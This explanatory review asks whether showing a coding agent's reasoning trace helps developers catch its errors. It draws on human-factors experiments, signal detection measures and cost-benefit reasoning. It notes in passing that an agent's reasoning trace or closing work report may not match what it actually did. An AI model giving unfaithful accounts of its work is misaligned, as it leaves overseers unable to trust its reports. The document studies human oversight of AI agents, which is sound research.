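# Does showing an agent's reasoning to expert operators improve their oversight?

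## What counts as showing an agent's reasoning, and how is oversight measured?

Coding agents are programs that use a language model to write and change software. A developer describes a task, and the agent searches the code, edits files, runs tests and returns a finished change, often with nobody watching while it works. The developer then accepts, corrects or rejects the change. Pilots, plant controllers and people who direct unmanned vehicles have faced similar decisions for decades. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use the term *operator* for someone who supervises an automated system and can accept, reject, correct or stop what it does. These researchers have run many experiments on whether operators make better decisions when the system shows its reasons.

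Suppose a developer asks an agent to stop a web shop from charging some customers twice. When the agent finishes, the developer can read the diff, a line-by-line list of changes to the code. The diff is the agent's output, and a good reviewer can judge it without knowing how the agent arrived at it. The developer might also read several other things.

The *action trace* is the record of what the agent did: the commands it ran, the files it edited, its other tool calls and the results. It might show the developer that the payment tests failed on the first run and passed on the second. The *reasoning trace* is the text the language model writes while working out what to do, before or between its actions. In it, the developer might find a passage about locking the database, a remark that this would be too slow, and a decision to check for repeated order numbers instead. Anthropic's *Extended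 thinking*, a page of documentation for programmers, describes the model writing such text before its final answer and between tool calls, where it reasons about each result before its next step. Providers often replace the raw text with a shorter *reasoning summary*. At Anthropic, a different model from the one that did the reasoning writes this summary. The *work report* is the agent's closing account of what it changed, checked and delivered, and may be as short as "Fixed the double charge; all tests pass."

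These texts differ in how well they serve as evidence of what happened. The software around the model logs the action trace as events happen. A language model writes the reasoning trace, the summary and the work report, and nothing guarantees that they match the events. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls the account of checking that accompanies a model's answer "a narrative of due diligence rather than evidence". The degree to which a reasoning trace reflects what actually produced the model's output is called *faithfulness*.

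Older automation rarely raised the problem of errors that don't appear in the displayed reasoning. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), a program advised participants which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission and showed bar charts of how it had scored each one. When the program overlooked a relevant factor, such as rain, the symbol for that factor was missing from the chart. The experimenters had built the display to match the error, so anyone who read the chart closely enough could find the mistake. A developer reading a reasoning trace can't be sure that the agent's mistakes will appear in it.

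### Three levels of transparency

*Transparency* here means displaying what an automated system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments, distinguishes two uses of the word. Research on oversight concerns "seeing-into", where the designer exposes a machine's workings. The other use, "seeing-through", is nearly the opposite, because the designer makes the machine so unobtrusive that its user forgets it is there.

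Nearly half of the experiments in that review based their displays on the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model. Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed it at the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), for people who work with robots and planning software. The model sorts what a display can contain into three levels. For each level, the table gives an example from unmanned vehicles and something a coding agent could show in the double-charge case.

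| Level | Content | Unmanned vehicles | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and current actions | Present state, aims, plans | A dashed line on a map for a proposed route | The task as the agent has restated it, its list of steps, the file it is editing now |
| 2. Rationale | Reasons, constraints, trade-offs | "Dense fog ahead" as the reason for a new route | Why it checks order numbers and does not lock the database; which interfaces it must leave alone |
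| 3. Projected outcomes and uncertainty | Predicted consequences, chance of success, limits | Expected fuel use and time of arrival | Which tests should now pass, what else the change could break, what it has not checked |

The levels follow the psychologist Mica Endsley's older account of *situation awareness*, in which a person notices what is happening, understands it, and foresees what comes next, with each step building on the one before. The display levels don't have to build on one another. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later statement of the model, calls them independent, and the 2014 report gives the example of an operator short of time who needs only the proposed action and its likely outcome. A coding agent could therefore show its plan and its list of unchecked risks, leave out its reasoning, and still be transparent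 in the model's sense.

None of the developer's documents fits neatly into one level. An action trace gives Level 1 information about past actions. A work report also gives mostly Level 1 information, and reaches Level 3 only if it lists what the agent left unchecked. The reasoning trace is the obvious source for Level 2, but it mixes all three levels in the order the model wrote them and includes ideas the model abandoned.

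Displayed reasoning also varies in length. In the fog example, the rationale is three words. For models that take a fixed allowance of reasoning, Anthropic suggests that programmers start with 16,000 tokens or more for complex tasks. A token is a word or a piece of one, so 16,000 tokens is roughly 12,000 English words, although the model may use far fewer. The Army researchers wanted designers to simplify what they display, and expected workload to rise with the amount an operator has to read. A raw reasoning trace and a three-word rationale both count as "showing the reasoning", but a result about one may not apply to the other.

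### Accepting and rejecting

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, call oversight effective when it reliably reduces the risks of using the system. Whether a display helps with that depends on how operators respond to right outputs and to wrong ones, counted separately. Operators can accept or reject either kind, which gives four possible outcomes. Chen and colleagues at the Army laboratory name these outcomes using terms from signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people detect faint sounds and lights.

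| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Hit | Miss |
| Output is wrong | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The *hit rate* is the share of right outputs that the operator accepts. The *correct rejection rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the operator rejects. It is the most direct measure of oversight because it shows how many errors the operator stopped. Wrong outputs that the operator accepts are *false alarms*. When the operator accepts them because they rely on the system more than its reliability warrants, this is called *overtrust*. Neither rate means much alone, because an operator who rejects everything has a perfect correct rejection rate but a hit rate of zero.

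The Army report adds an outcome that the two-by-two table doesn't include, in which an operator rightly overrides a wrong output but replaces it with something equally wrong. This can easily happen with code, but not when the choice is between Plan A and Plan B.

Many experiments report trust instead. They typically ask participants to rate how far they agree with statements about the system, on a scale from one to five, which measures their attitude. Chen and colleagues said they did not expect trust to rise with transparency, since an operator who sees more of an unreliable system should trust it less. They hoped trust would match the system's reliability. A higher rating after someone adds a rationale to the display could therefore be good or bad, depending on how reliable the system is.

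An operator's confidence in the decision has the same weakness. If a developer feels 90% sure about every change, sound or faulty, a researcher cannot use those ratings to judge how well the developer tells the two apart. Confidence becomes informative when the researcher compares it with the truth, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), a standard guide to the calculations, explains how. The researcher treats each step on the rating scale as a possible cut-off between accepting and rejecting, calculates the hit and false-alarm rates at each cut-off, and plots one against the other. The area under the curve runs from 0.5, for an operator who cannot tell sound changes from faulty ones, to 1, for one who always can.

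Overall accuracy compares decisions with the truth, but it combines two abilities that oversight needs to measure separately, accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. If 75 of 100 recommendations are right, an operator who accepts all of them without reading is 75% accurate and has caught none of the 25 errors. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Usually the inspectors can still tell good items from bad but have become less willing to call an item faulty. The remedies based on this finding would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at telling the items apart. Accuracy can also stay the same when people's willingness to accept an answer changes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), an online experiment with 290 people, found that AI recommendations lowered the amount of evidence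 people required without changing their accuracy.

### A worked example

Signal detection theory separates the two abilities. It supposes that every output makes some inner impression of soundness on the operator. Right outputs look sounder on average, but the impressions overlap, because some good code looks odd and some bad code looks fine. The operator accepts whatever passes a personal threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average impression of right outputs and that of wrong ones, in standard deviations. *Bias*, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the neutral point between them. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the formulas are:

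d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the operator cannot tell whether the agent is right or wrong. A negative c means the operator leans towards accepting either way.

In a hypothetical example, an operator receives 100 recommendations, 75 right and 25 wrong, first without rationales and then with them.

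| | Without rationale | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 75) | 60 | 69 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 25) | 15 | 15 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 92% |
| Correct rejection rate | 60% | 60% |
| Overall accuracy | 75% | 84% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.10 | 1.66 |
| Bias, c | −0.29 | −0.58 |

Without the rationale, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.40) is −0.253, which gives a d′ of 1.095 and a c of −0.294. With it, z(H) rises to 1.405 and z(F) does not change. Accuracy rises by nine points and d′ by about half. This gain is real, because the operator accepts nine sound recommendations that would otherwise have been rejected. But the operator still accepts ten wrong ones, so the rationale has not helped catch errors.

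The operator has become better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones but also readier to accept recommendations in general, so they reject about as many wrong ones as before. If the operator had kept the old threshold, a d′ of 1.66 would have meant rejecting about 18 of the 25 wrong recommendations and accepting about 65 of the 75 right ones. A study that reports only accuracy, or only d′, would count the operator's actual performance as a success for oversight.

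Leaning towards acceptance is not necessarily a mistake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, sets the best threshold for rejecting an output at the odds that the output is right, multiplied by what is at stake when it is right and divided by what is at stake when it is wrong. If three recommendations are right for every wrong one and the stakes are equal, the operator should reject only on evidence at least three times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. That threshold favours accepting, and the operator with the rationale is close to the ideal. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly reports that leaning towards acceptance improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt them when it is less accurate.

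If letting an error through is three times as harmful as rejecting good work, the best threshold becomes neutral. The operator in the example would then catch about 20 of the 25 errors but also reject about 15 sound recommendations. For code that handles payments, the difference in harm is probably at least that large.

The calculation of d′ assumes that both sets of impressions follow normal distributions with the same spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread particularly doubtful. If the spreads differ, d′ changes with bias, so a rise in d′ that comes with a shift in c may reflect the change in bias rather than better discrimination. Most experiments also include few wrong recommendations. With 25 of them, one decision moves the correct rejection rate by four percentage points, and d′ becomes infinite if an operator catches them all. Researchers avoid this infinite value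 with a small correction, such as adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total used for each rate.

Papers also differ in what they call a hit. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* and *Beyond Accuracy* use the term for a caught error, which reverses the convention used here. The choice doesn't affect sensitivity, but it changes the sign of c, so a negative value in those papers means a lean towards rejecting.

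Oversight of code is also hard to measure because it can be difficult to know what was wrong with the code. In a laboratory task, the experimenter decides beforehand which recommendations are bad. A working developer may never find out about a *silent defect*, an error in the agent's code that the visible tests do not reveal, so researchers have to plant such defects or look for them afterwards. One change can also contain ten sound edits and a single bad one, so recording only whether the developer accepted or rejected the whole change is too coarse. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* addresses the same problem in written work by scoring each statement separately, giving candidates credit for correcting a false statement and penalizing them for altering a true one. A code review could similarly be scored defect by defect.

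### Situation awareness and workload

Experiments on transparency usually measure two more things. One is situation awareness, which researchers test by questioning operators during the task. A common technique is to freeze the simulation, hide the screen and ask what is going on. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) asked participants about the activities of a simulated ground vehicle and kept their answers separate from their trust and workload scores. A similar test for developers would ask them, without looking at the screen, which files the agent has changed, why it chose to check order numbers, and which tests would fail if that check had a mistake in it. A developer could answer all of this correctly and still approve a faulty change, because they could understand the agent's reasons without noticing that they are bad.

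*Workload* is the mental effort that a task demands. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, most often NASA's Task Load Index, which participants fill in after a session. Tatasciore and colleagues asked participants to rate their workload from one to ten within five seconds of each mission, so the ratings relied less on memory. Other researchers measure pupil size, which increases with effort, or give people a second task and measure how much their performance on it drops. Accepting everything unread takes the least effort, so a fall in workload counts in favour of a display only if the correct rejection rate has not fallen.

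## Why might seeing the reasoning help, and why might it hurt?

People usually automate a task because a machine does it more reliably than they can, and then ask someone to watch the machine in case it fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this works badly, with examples from process plants and cockpits. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) defines an irony in Bainbridge's sense as a solution that makes the problem bigger.

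Operators who no longer control a plant by hand lose the skill to do it. They also lack an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators may arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to step in during an emergency doesn't have that time. Even a highly motivated person can watch a display attentively for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

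Bainbridge also pointed out that if managers installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear how even an attentive operator can judge which of its decisions to accept. She called this "an impossible task".

Mica Endsley, whose account of situation awareness the three transparency levels follow, calls the general pattern the automation conundrum. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes how, as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators' situation awareness falls and they become less likely to take over successfully. The half-hour limit matters less for coding agents, because a developer who reviews finished changes doesn't have to watch a quiet screen. But the developer didn't write any of the code, and if the last forty changes were fine, they have little reason to read the next one closely.

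### What 18 experiments found

Researchers measured this trade-off in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A program that only gathers and analyses information has a lower degree than one that also chooses an action or carries it out. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, counting two results as tied unless they differed significantly. They calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1, for each experiment and averaged the values.

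| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better results in normal operation and worse results after a breakdown. Workload also fell, but the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. The trade-off was steeper in six experiments comparing programs that only analysed information with programs that also selected an action. The correlations in that group were +0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 for recovery after a breakdown, although the second figure must rest on very few experiments, since only nine of the full 18 measured recovery. Coding agents, like the second kind of program, select actions, and they also carry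 them out.

These results concern a complete breakdown, after which the operator does the whole task by hand. That is a different job from spotting one faulty change among many good ones. The experiments also varied how much the machine did, not how much it showed. The researchers looked for signs that clearer displays softened the trade-off and found none, but they thought they had too little data to conclude that displays don't help.

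Transparency might reduce the drawbacks of automation while keeping all of its benefits, which van de Merwe and colleagues call a potential "free lunch". Bainbridge had already argued that operators who disagree with a computer need to be able to trace how it reached its decisions. She expected this to limit the computer to methods and speeds that people could follow.

### How displayed reasoning could help or hurt

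Suppose the agent fixing the double charges writes that order numbers are unique, so checking for repeats is enough. This could make the fix easier to check, because the developer can go straight to the code that creates order numbers instead of working out the whole design from the diff. It may also expose a wrong premise, if the developer happens to know that the numbers start again every January. And if the trace includes a plan to delete duplicate payments, a developer who reads it while the agent is still working can stop the deletion before it happens.

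The same text could also hurt oversight. Reading it takes time the developer might have spent on the diff. At 250 words a minute, a 12,000-word trace would take 48 minutes. Developers may also take a fluent rationale as a sign of competence, although a language model can write fluently about a bad change. A remark such as "this may not cover refunds" can unsettle a developer who cannot tell whether the agent dealt with refunds later. Researchers raised a similar worry about ambiguous detail after experiments on routing military convoys.

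Van de Merwe and colleagues explain that extra information could raise operators' workload, because it takes effort to absorb, or lower it, because operators may not have to work the information out themselves. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. A U.S. Air Force report on autonomy lists longer decision times, often without the hoped-for gain in accuracy, among the known problems of decision aids.

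### When is a check worth making?

Most of these effects fit into one inequality. Checking an output pays when

p × q × L > c

Here p is the operator's estimate of the chance that the output is wrong, q is the chance that a check would find the error, L is the loss if the error gets through, and c is the work a check takes. (This c is not the c that stands for bias in signal detection theory.) The numbers in the table are illustrative, with L and c in minutes of work.

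| Situation | p | q | L | c | Benefit of checking | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 0.2 | 0.5 | 60 | 10 | 6 | No |
| Rationale makes checking cheaper | 0.2 | 0.5 | 60 | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Rationale also makes an error seem less likely | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60 | 4 | 1.5 | No |
| The same, but an error costs ten times as much | 0.05 | 0.5 | 600 | 4 | 15 | Yes |

Without a rationale, ten minutes of checking would save six minutes on average, so a developer who wants to save time accepts the change unread. A rationale that shortens the check to four minutes makes it worthwhile. But if reading the rationale also leads the developer to believe that the agent is wrong only one time in twenty, they expect the check to save only 1.5 minutes and skip it again. With these figures, the developer stops checking once p, their estimate of the chance that the agent is wrong, drops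 below about 0.13.

Stopping is reasonable if the agent's rationales are less convincing when its changes are wrong. If the agent is still wrong one time in five however convincing its rationale is, the developer gives up six minutes of benefit to save four.

When a developer reads the rationale instead of inspecting the work, q changes. Suppose the developer spends all four minutes on the rationale and catches only one error in ten, so q is 0.1. The true benefit is then 1.2 minutes. A developer who still believes that q is 0.5 will keep making the check and feel diligent, even though it takes more time than it saves.

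If the reasoning contains ambiguous detail, the estimate must also include the time lost when the operator rejects good work. Suppose 80% of changes are sound, a confused developer rejects one in ten of those, and redoing each takes 30 minutes. The developer then loses an average of 0.8 × 0.1 × 30, or 2.4 minutes per change, which is more than the two minutes saved by the faster check.

The loss L also depends on who bears it. The developer may lose an hour to a bad payment fix, while the shop loses customers. Skipping the check can therefore make sense for the developer even when it harms others.

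### Attention and the cost of checking

Research on supervisory monitoring, or watching automation while doing other things, similarly treats attention as limited. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency appears when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. In the inequality, competing tasks raise c, because ten minutes spent on review can't be spent on those tasks.

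*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to the way people divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. Its optimal strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. The inequality implies that the best strategy does depend on reliability, since p should fall as reliability rises. The difference presumably comes from how each approach weighs a glance against a missed failure. When the researchers applied their model to earlier data, people with constantly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently at first but improved over time, which fits poorly with the idea that they had become complacent. To show that people are complacent about a reliable system, one has to know how often it was worth checking as well as how often they checked.

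Bainbridge's half-hour limit is harder to explain by the effort of checking. It implies that people sometimes fail to notice an error even when noticing it would be worth the effort, and making the check easier will not fix that.

### Do people respond to these costs?

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested a cost-benefit account close to the inequality. They ran five studies with 731 online crowd workers, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. The researchers measured how often people accepted wrong suggestions, which is the false-alarm rate.

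Highlighting the route made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In 50 by 50 mazes, which take much more effort to solve alone, it led participants to accept fewer wrong suggestions. Giving the same route in words ("left, left, up, right") did no better than giving no explanation, even in the hardest mazes. Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. So when the researchers changed the effort of checking or the reward for being right, behaviour moved in the direction the inequality implies.

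In a small exploratory study, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. This made the errors visible, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

The maze explanations were designed so that anyone who followed the route could see every mistake, but a reasoning trace doesn't guarantee this. A trace is also more like the written directions than the highlighted route, because the developer has to match sentences to lines of code. But developers have more at stake than the crowd workers' 50 cents, and they know far more about code than a crowd worker knows about mazes.

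### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. It compares a good explanation to the certificate for a hard mathematical problem, which may take very long to find but little time to check. For example, a person can quickly check a highlighted route through a maze. A list of the factors that most influenced a prediction doesn't let people verify it, because a program can weigh sensible factors and still be wrong.

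Fok and Weld collected 29 published results and asked whether people working with an AI and its explanations did better than either did alone, which is a stricter standard than beating a person without help. The combination did better in all five cases where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, including the mazes and two kinds of trivia question. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence score. This pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public.

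In their table, written rationales helped with trivia questions but not with questions about long documents, so the theory does not imply that reasoning traces help or hurt in general. A developer can check the claim "Order numbers are unique; see the function that creates them" by reading that function, but "I considered several approaches and this is the most robust" gives them nothing to check.

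Verification can often prove one answer but not its opposite. A legal route proves that the maze has a way out, but an illegal route doesn't prove that it has none. Similarly, a failing test can prove that code has a fault, but code that passes its tests may still have a silent defect. Choosing the best option is harder still. Fok and Weld expect that someone looking for the nearest of three exits would gain little from seeing the route to one of them, but would benefit from seeing the shortest route to each. By the same logic, a developer choosing between checking order numbers and locking the database needs to see both options worked out.

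Fok and Weld also argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. If a trace misdescribes how the agent found a fix but names a test that would expose any mistake, the developer can still run the test. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do. A developer who works with the same agent every day needs that knowledge to estimate p.

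In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) also want to put verification ahead of explanation, but they mean a more institutional kind, in which qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. This could give developers a more reliable estimate of an agent's error rate, but they still wouldn't know whether a particular change is wrong.

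### Predictions that experiments can test

The possible effects of a rationale leave different traces in the hit rate and the correct rejection rate.

| Main effect of the rationale | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Makes checking cheaper | Same or higher | Higher |
| Exposes wrong premises | Same or higher | Higher, but only for errors that appear in the rationale |
| Makes the system seem more competent | Higher | Lower |
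| Takes attention away from the output | Little change | Lower |
| Adds ambiguous detail | Lower | Same or lower |

If people check an agent's output only when checking seems worth the effort, displayed reasoning should help most when the output is hard to inspect and the reasoning points to something easy to check. The benefit should shrink if the same content is made longer or harder to match to the output. People should also be less easily misled by a persuasive rationale when the stakes are higher. Experiments in which people read a language model's reasoning can test this explanation more rigorously by including errors that the reasoning does not mention.

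On this account, expertise could make the rationale either more or less useful. Verification takes knowledge of the task, so a skilled developer should be quicker to see that order numbers are not unique. But the same developer may be able to find the fault in the diff within a few minutes, in which case the rationale would save little time.

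## Do operators judge automated advice better when they see its rationale?

The most direct tests of these predictions use a simulated task in which participants send one of two uninhabited vehicles to search an area. Psychologists at the University of Western Australia designed the task with advice from Australian defence scientists. A program called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A, and the participant either accepts it or switches to the other, Plan B.

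### A mission, step by step

In the version that Tatasciore and colleagues used in 2024, a map shows each vehicle's route to the search area. Three scores beside each vehicle show its travel time, its fuel use and how easily others could discover it. Lower is better for all three. Another window shows the weight of each score for the mission, for example 80%, 10% and 10%. The map also has four symbols for conditions such as rain, each with a number to add to or subtract from one of the scores. Only symbols on a vehicle's route affect its scores.

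Suppose time counts for 80%. The ground vehicle needs 30 minutes and the aircraft 26, but a storm on the aircraft's route adds eight, so the ground vehicle is the right choice. If the Recommender doesn't account for the storm, it proposes the aircraft.

With low transparency, the participant sees the recommendation and a table in which the more important measures have larger rows. With high transparency, the table also marks which vehicle the program rated better on each measure, and three bar charts show how it calculated the scores. In the storm example, the chart for time would show 26 minutes for the aircraft, with no storm symbol above the bar. On other missions, the program takes the storm into account but adds the wrong number, which the chart shows.

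Participants can catch either mistake by comparing the chart with the map. But if they look only at the chart, it will usually support the recommendation, because the chart and the recommendation contain the same mistake.

For one in ten correct recommendations, the chart contained an error too small to change the answer. The researchers included these errors so that participants couldn't simply reject a plan whenever they noticed a mistake. Participants had 25 seconds to decide, and after each mission they learned whether they and the Recommender had been right.

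### How 131 students used the charts

The participants were undergraduates with an average age of 20. They watched a training presentation, completed 20 missions without help, and then completed 200 with the Recommender, half with each display. They knew the Recommender was "only reasonably reliable"; it was right 75% of the time. They could earn up to 30 Australian dollars for good performance.

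| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 86% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias, c | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time per correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Every difference except the one in correct rejections was statistically significant. (One summary table in the paper has the two hit rates the wrong way round, but its text and its more detailed table agree with the figures here.)

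In a block of 100 missions, the charts led the average participant to accept about four more of the 75 correct recommendations, but the participant still accepted about seven of the 25 wrong ones. Overall accuracy rose by about four percentage points, to roughly 86%, and nearly all of the gain came from accepting more correct recommendations.

During training, the same students had chosen the right vehicle on about 83% of missions without advice, taking about 14 seconds per mission. With low-transparency advice, they were therefore faster but about as accurate as they had been alone. This comparison probably makes the advice look more helpful than it was, because the students had more practice by the time they received it.

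The shift towards accepting brought participants closer to the response bias that maximises overall accuracy. When three recommendations are right for every wrong one and both kinds of error are equally serious, the best value of c is −ln(3)/d′, which is about −0.6 for participants' sensitivity with the simpler display and −0.5 for their sensitivity with the charts. Participants were less inclined to accept than this in both conditions. If accepting a wrong recommendation had been three times as serious as rejecting a right one, the best value would have been zero, and the charts would have moved participants further from it.

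### Confidence labels

About half of the participants also saw each recommendation labeled to show whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in it. They knew that the labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the labels were accurate. Each label appeared on half of the missions. On average, participants with labels did no better or worse than those without them on any measure.

The confidence labels changed how readily participants accepted the Recommender's advice, but hardly changed their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Participants accepted 91% of right recommendations when the Recommender was labelled highly confident, compared with 87% when it was labelled somewhat confident. They also rejected fewer of the wrong ones, 64% compared with 74%.

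This was a sensible response to the odds. Participants were right about 88% of the time on recommendations labelled "highly confident", and would have been right 90% of the time if they had accepted them all unread. On those labelled "somewhat confident", they were right about 82% of the time, compared with 60% if they had accepted them all. The researchers had hoped that the "somewhat confident" label would prompt people to study the charts more closely, making the charts more useful on those missions, but they found no sign of this.

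An older experiment had a better result. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots a program's advice about ice on their aircraft, and the pilots who saw the program's changing confidence accepted wrong advice less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. But the low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it, and some said they did.

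Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested confidence ratings in a ship-steering game. A program advised 56 students which way to turn to avoid a collision, and half of them also saw its confidence as a percentage. The ratings changed neither how often students followed the advice nor how safely they steered. On the eight occasions when the advice was wrong, students who saw the ratings followed it 61% of the time and the others did so 51% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance.

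The ratings may have been too uninformative to help. They ranged only from 65% to 80%, while the share of correct turn recommendations ranged from about 59% on the hardest problems to 100% on the easiest.

### Accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice?

The strongest evidence that a rationale can help people catch errors comes from Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016). Their participants chose between two plans for defending a base with unmanned vehicles. One display showed only the plan, a second added reasons, such as a vehicle's speed, and a third also listed uncertainties, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". Bhaskara (2017) reviewed the results for the Australian defence department in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*.

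Adding reasons to the advice improved the hit rate and the correct rejection rate by similar amounts. Adding uncertainties made little difference to the hit rate but raised the correct rejection rate by another 14 percentage points. Neither addition changed decision time or workload.

These participants may have caught more errors, when the Western Australian students did not, because the supporting information in the 2016 experiment was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Participants could therefore check a bad plan against the facts. In the Western Australian task, the charts repeated the program's mistake, so participants had to look elsewhere for correct information. The line about fog also differs from a confidence label because it names something to check.

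Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) used a similar task. Tatasciore and colleagues say this experiment and Mercado's showed that information about uncertainty can raise hit rates. A 2016 report of the Stowers work also found the highest hit rate on the display with the most information, but Bhaskara notes that it gave no statistics on whether the difference was significant. The Stowers work is better evidence about accepting good advice than about catching errors.

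Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people a Recommender that was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions. Everyone saw charts of its final scores, and half also saw how it had calculated them. Participants had to choose a vehicle and judge whether the charts were accurate. Accepting a correct plan counted as a hit only if they got both right.

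People who saw the calculations had a higher hit rate, took 13.5 seconds instead of 18 to make correct decisions, and reported less workload. The hit rate improved most with the less reliable program. Its users had a lower hit rate than users of the more reliable program when neither group saw the calculations, but not when both did.

Seeing the calculations did not increase the share of wrong plans that people rejected. Among people who saw them, those with the less reliable program rejected 76% of its wrong plans, while those with the more reliable program rejected 65%. The 65% figure is based on at most 12 wrong plans per person, but the lower rate still fits Endsley's conundrum, in which people become worse at stepping in as a system becomes more reliable. The researchers could not tell whether people had skipped the calculations or had read them without understanding the problem, and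 suggested tracking eye movements to find out.

| Experiment | Added to the display | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues, 2016 | Reasons | 76% to 87% | 55% to 67% |
| Mercado and colleagues, 2016 | Uncertainties | 87% to 89% | 67% to 81% |
| Gegoff and colleagues, 2023 | Calculations | 88% to 94% | No clear change |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024 | Ratings and calculations | 86% to 91% | 72% to 73% |

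Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023) found the same pattern shown in the last two rows. Sensitivity rose with transparency, mainly because people accepted more good advice. They also became more inclined to agree with the program.

An experiment with a similar task, by Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues (2021), had a worse outcome. Tatasciore and colleagues report that increased transparency made participants more inclined to agree with the advice, less likely to reject wrong advice and less able to tell right advice from wrong. They suggest that people don't always process the extra information well enough to check the advice.

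In all of these experiments, the rationale came with a recommendation. Some researchers suspect that a recommendation discourages people from thinking about the information for themselves. To test this, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, had 142 students choose vehicles both with and without a recommendation, and 96 of them also saw charts in both conditions. Without a recommendation, those 96 were slightly better at spotting inaccurate charts (94% compared with 93%), but they chose the right vehicle about 86% of the time, no more often than students without charts. The charts improved choices only when students also had a recommendation. Students with both chose correctly 91% of the time.

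In this experiment, students with charts took 17.8 seconds per correct decision, and students without them took 14.2. Most of the other experiments had no group without charts. Where decisions were faster in those experiments, the comparison was between a fuller display and a simpler one, so the results don't show that people decide faster with a rationale than without one.

### Time pressure, reminders and a choice of display

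Operators outside the laboratory are often in a hurry. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024), gave people either 25 or 12 seconds per mission. With less time, people judged the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. High transparency improved their accuracy, again mainly by increasing hits, but it didn't reduce the harm from time pressure. Similarly, the 2023 experiment by Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft found that transparency didn't offset the harm from having a second task.

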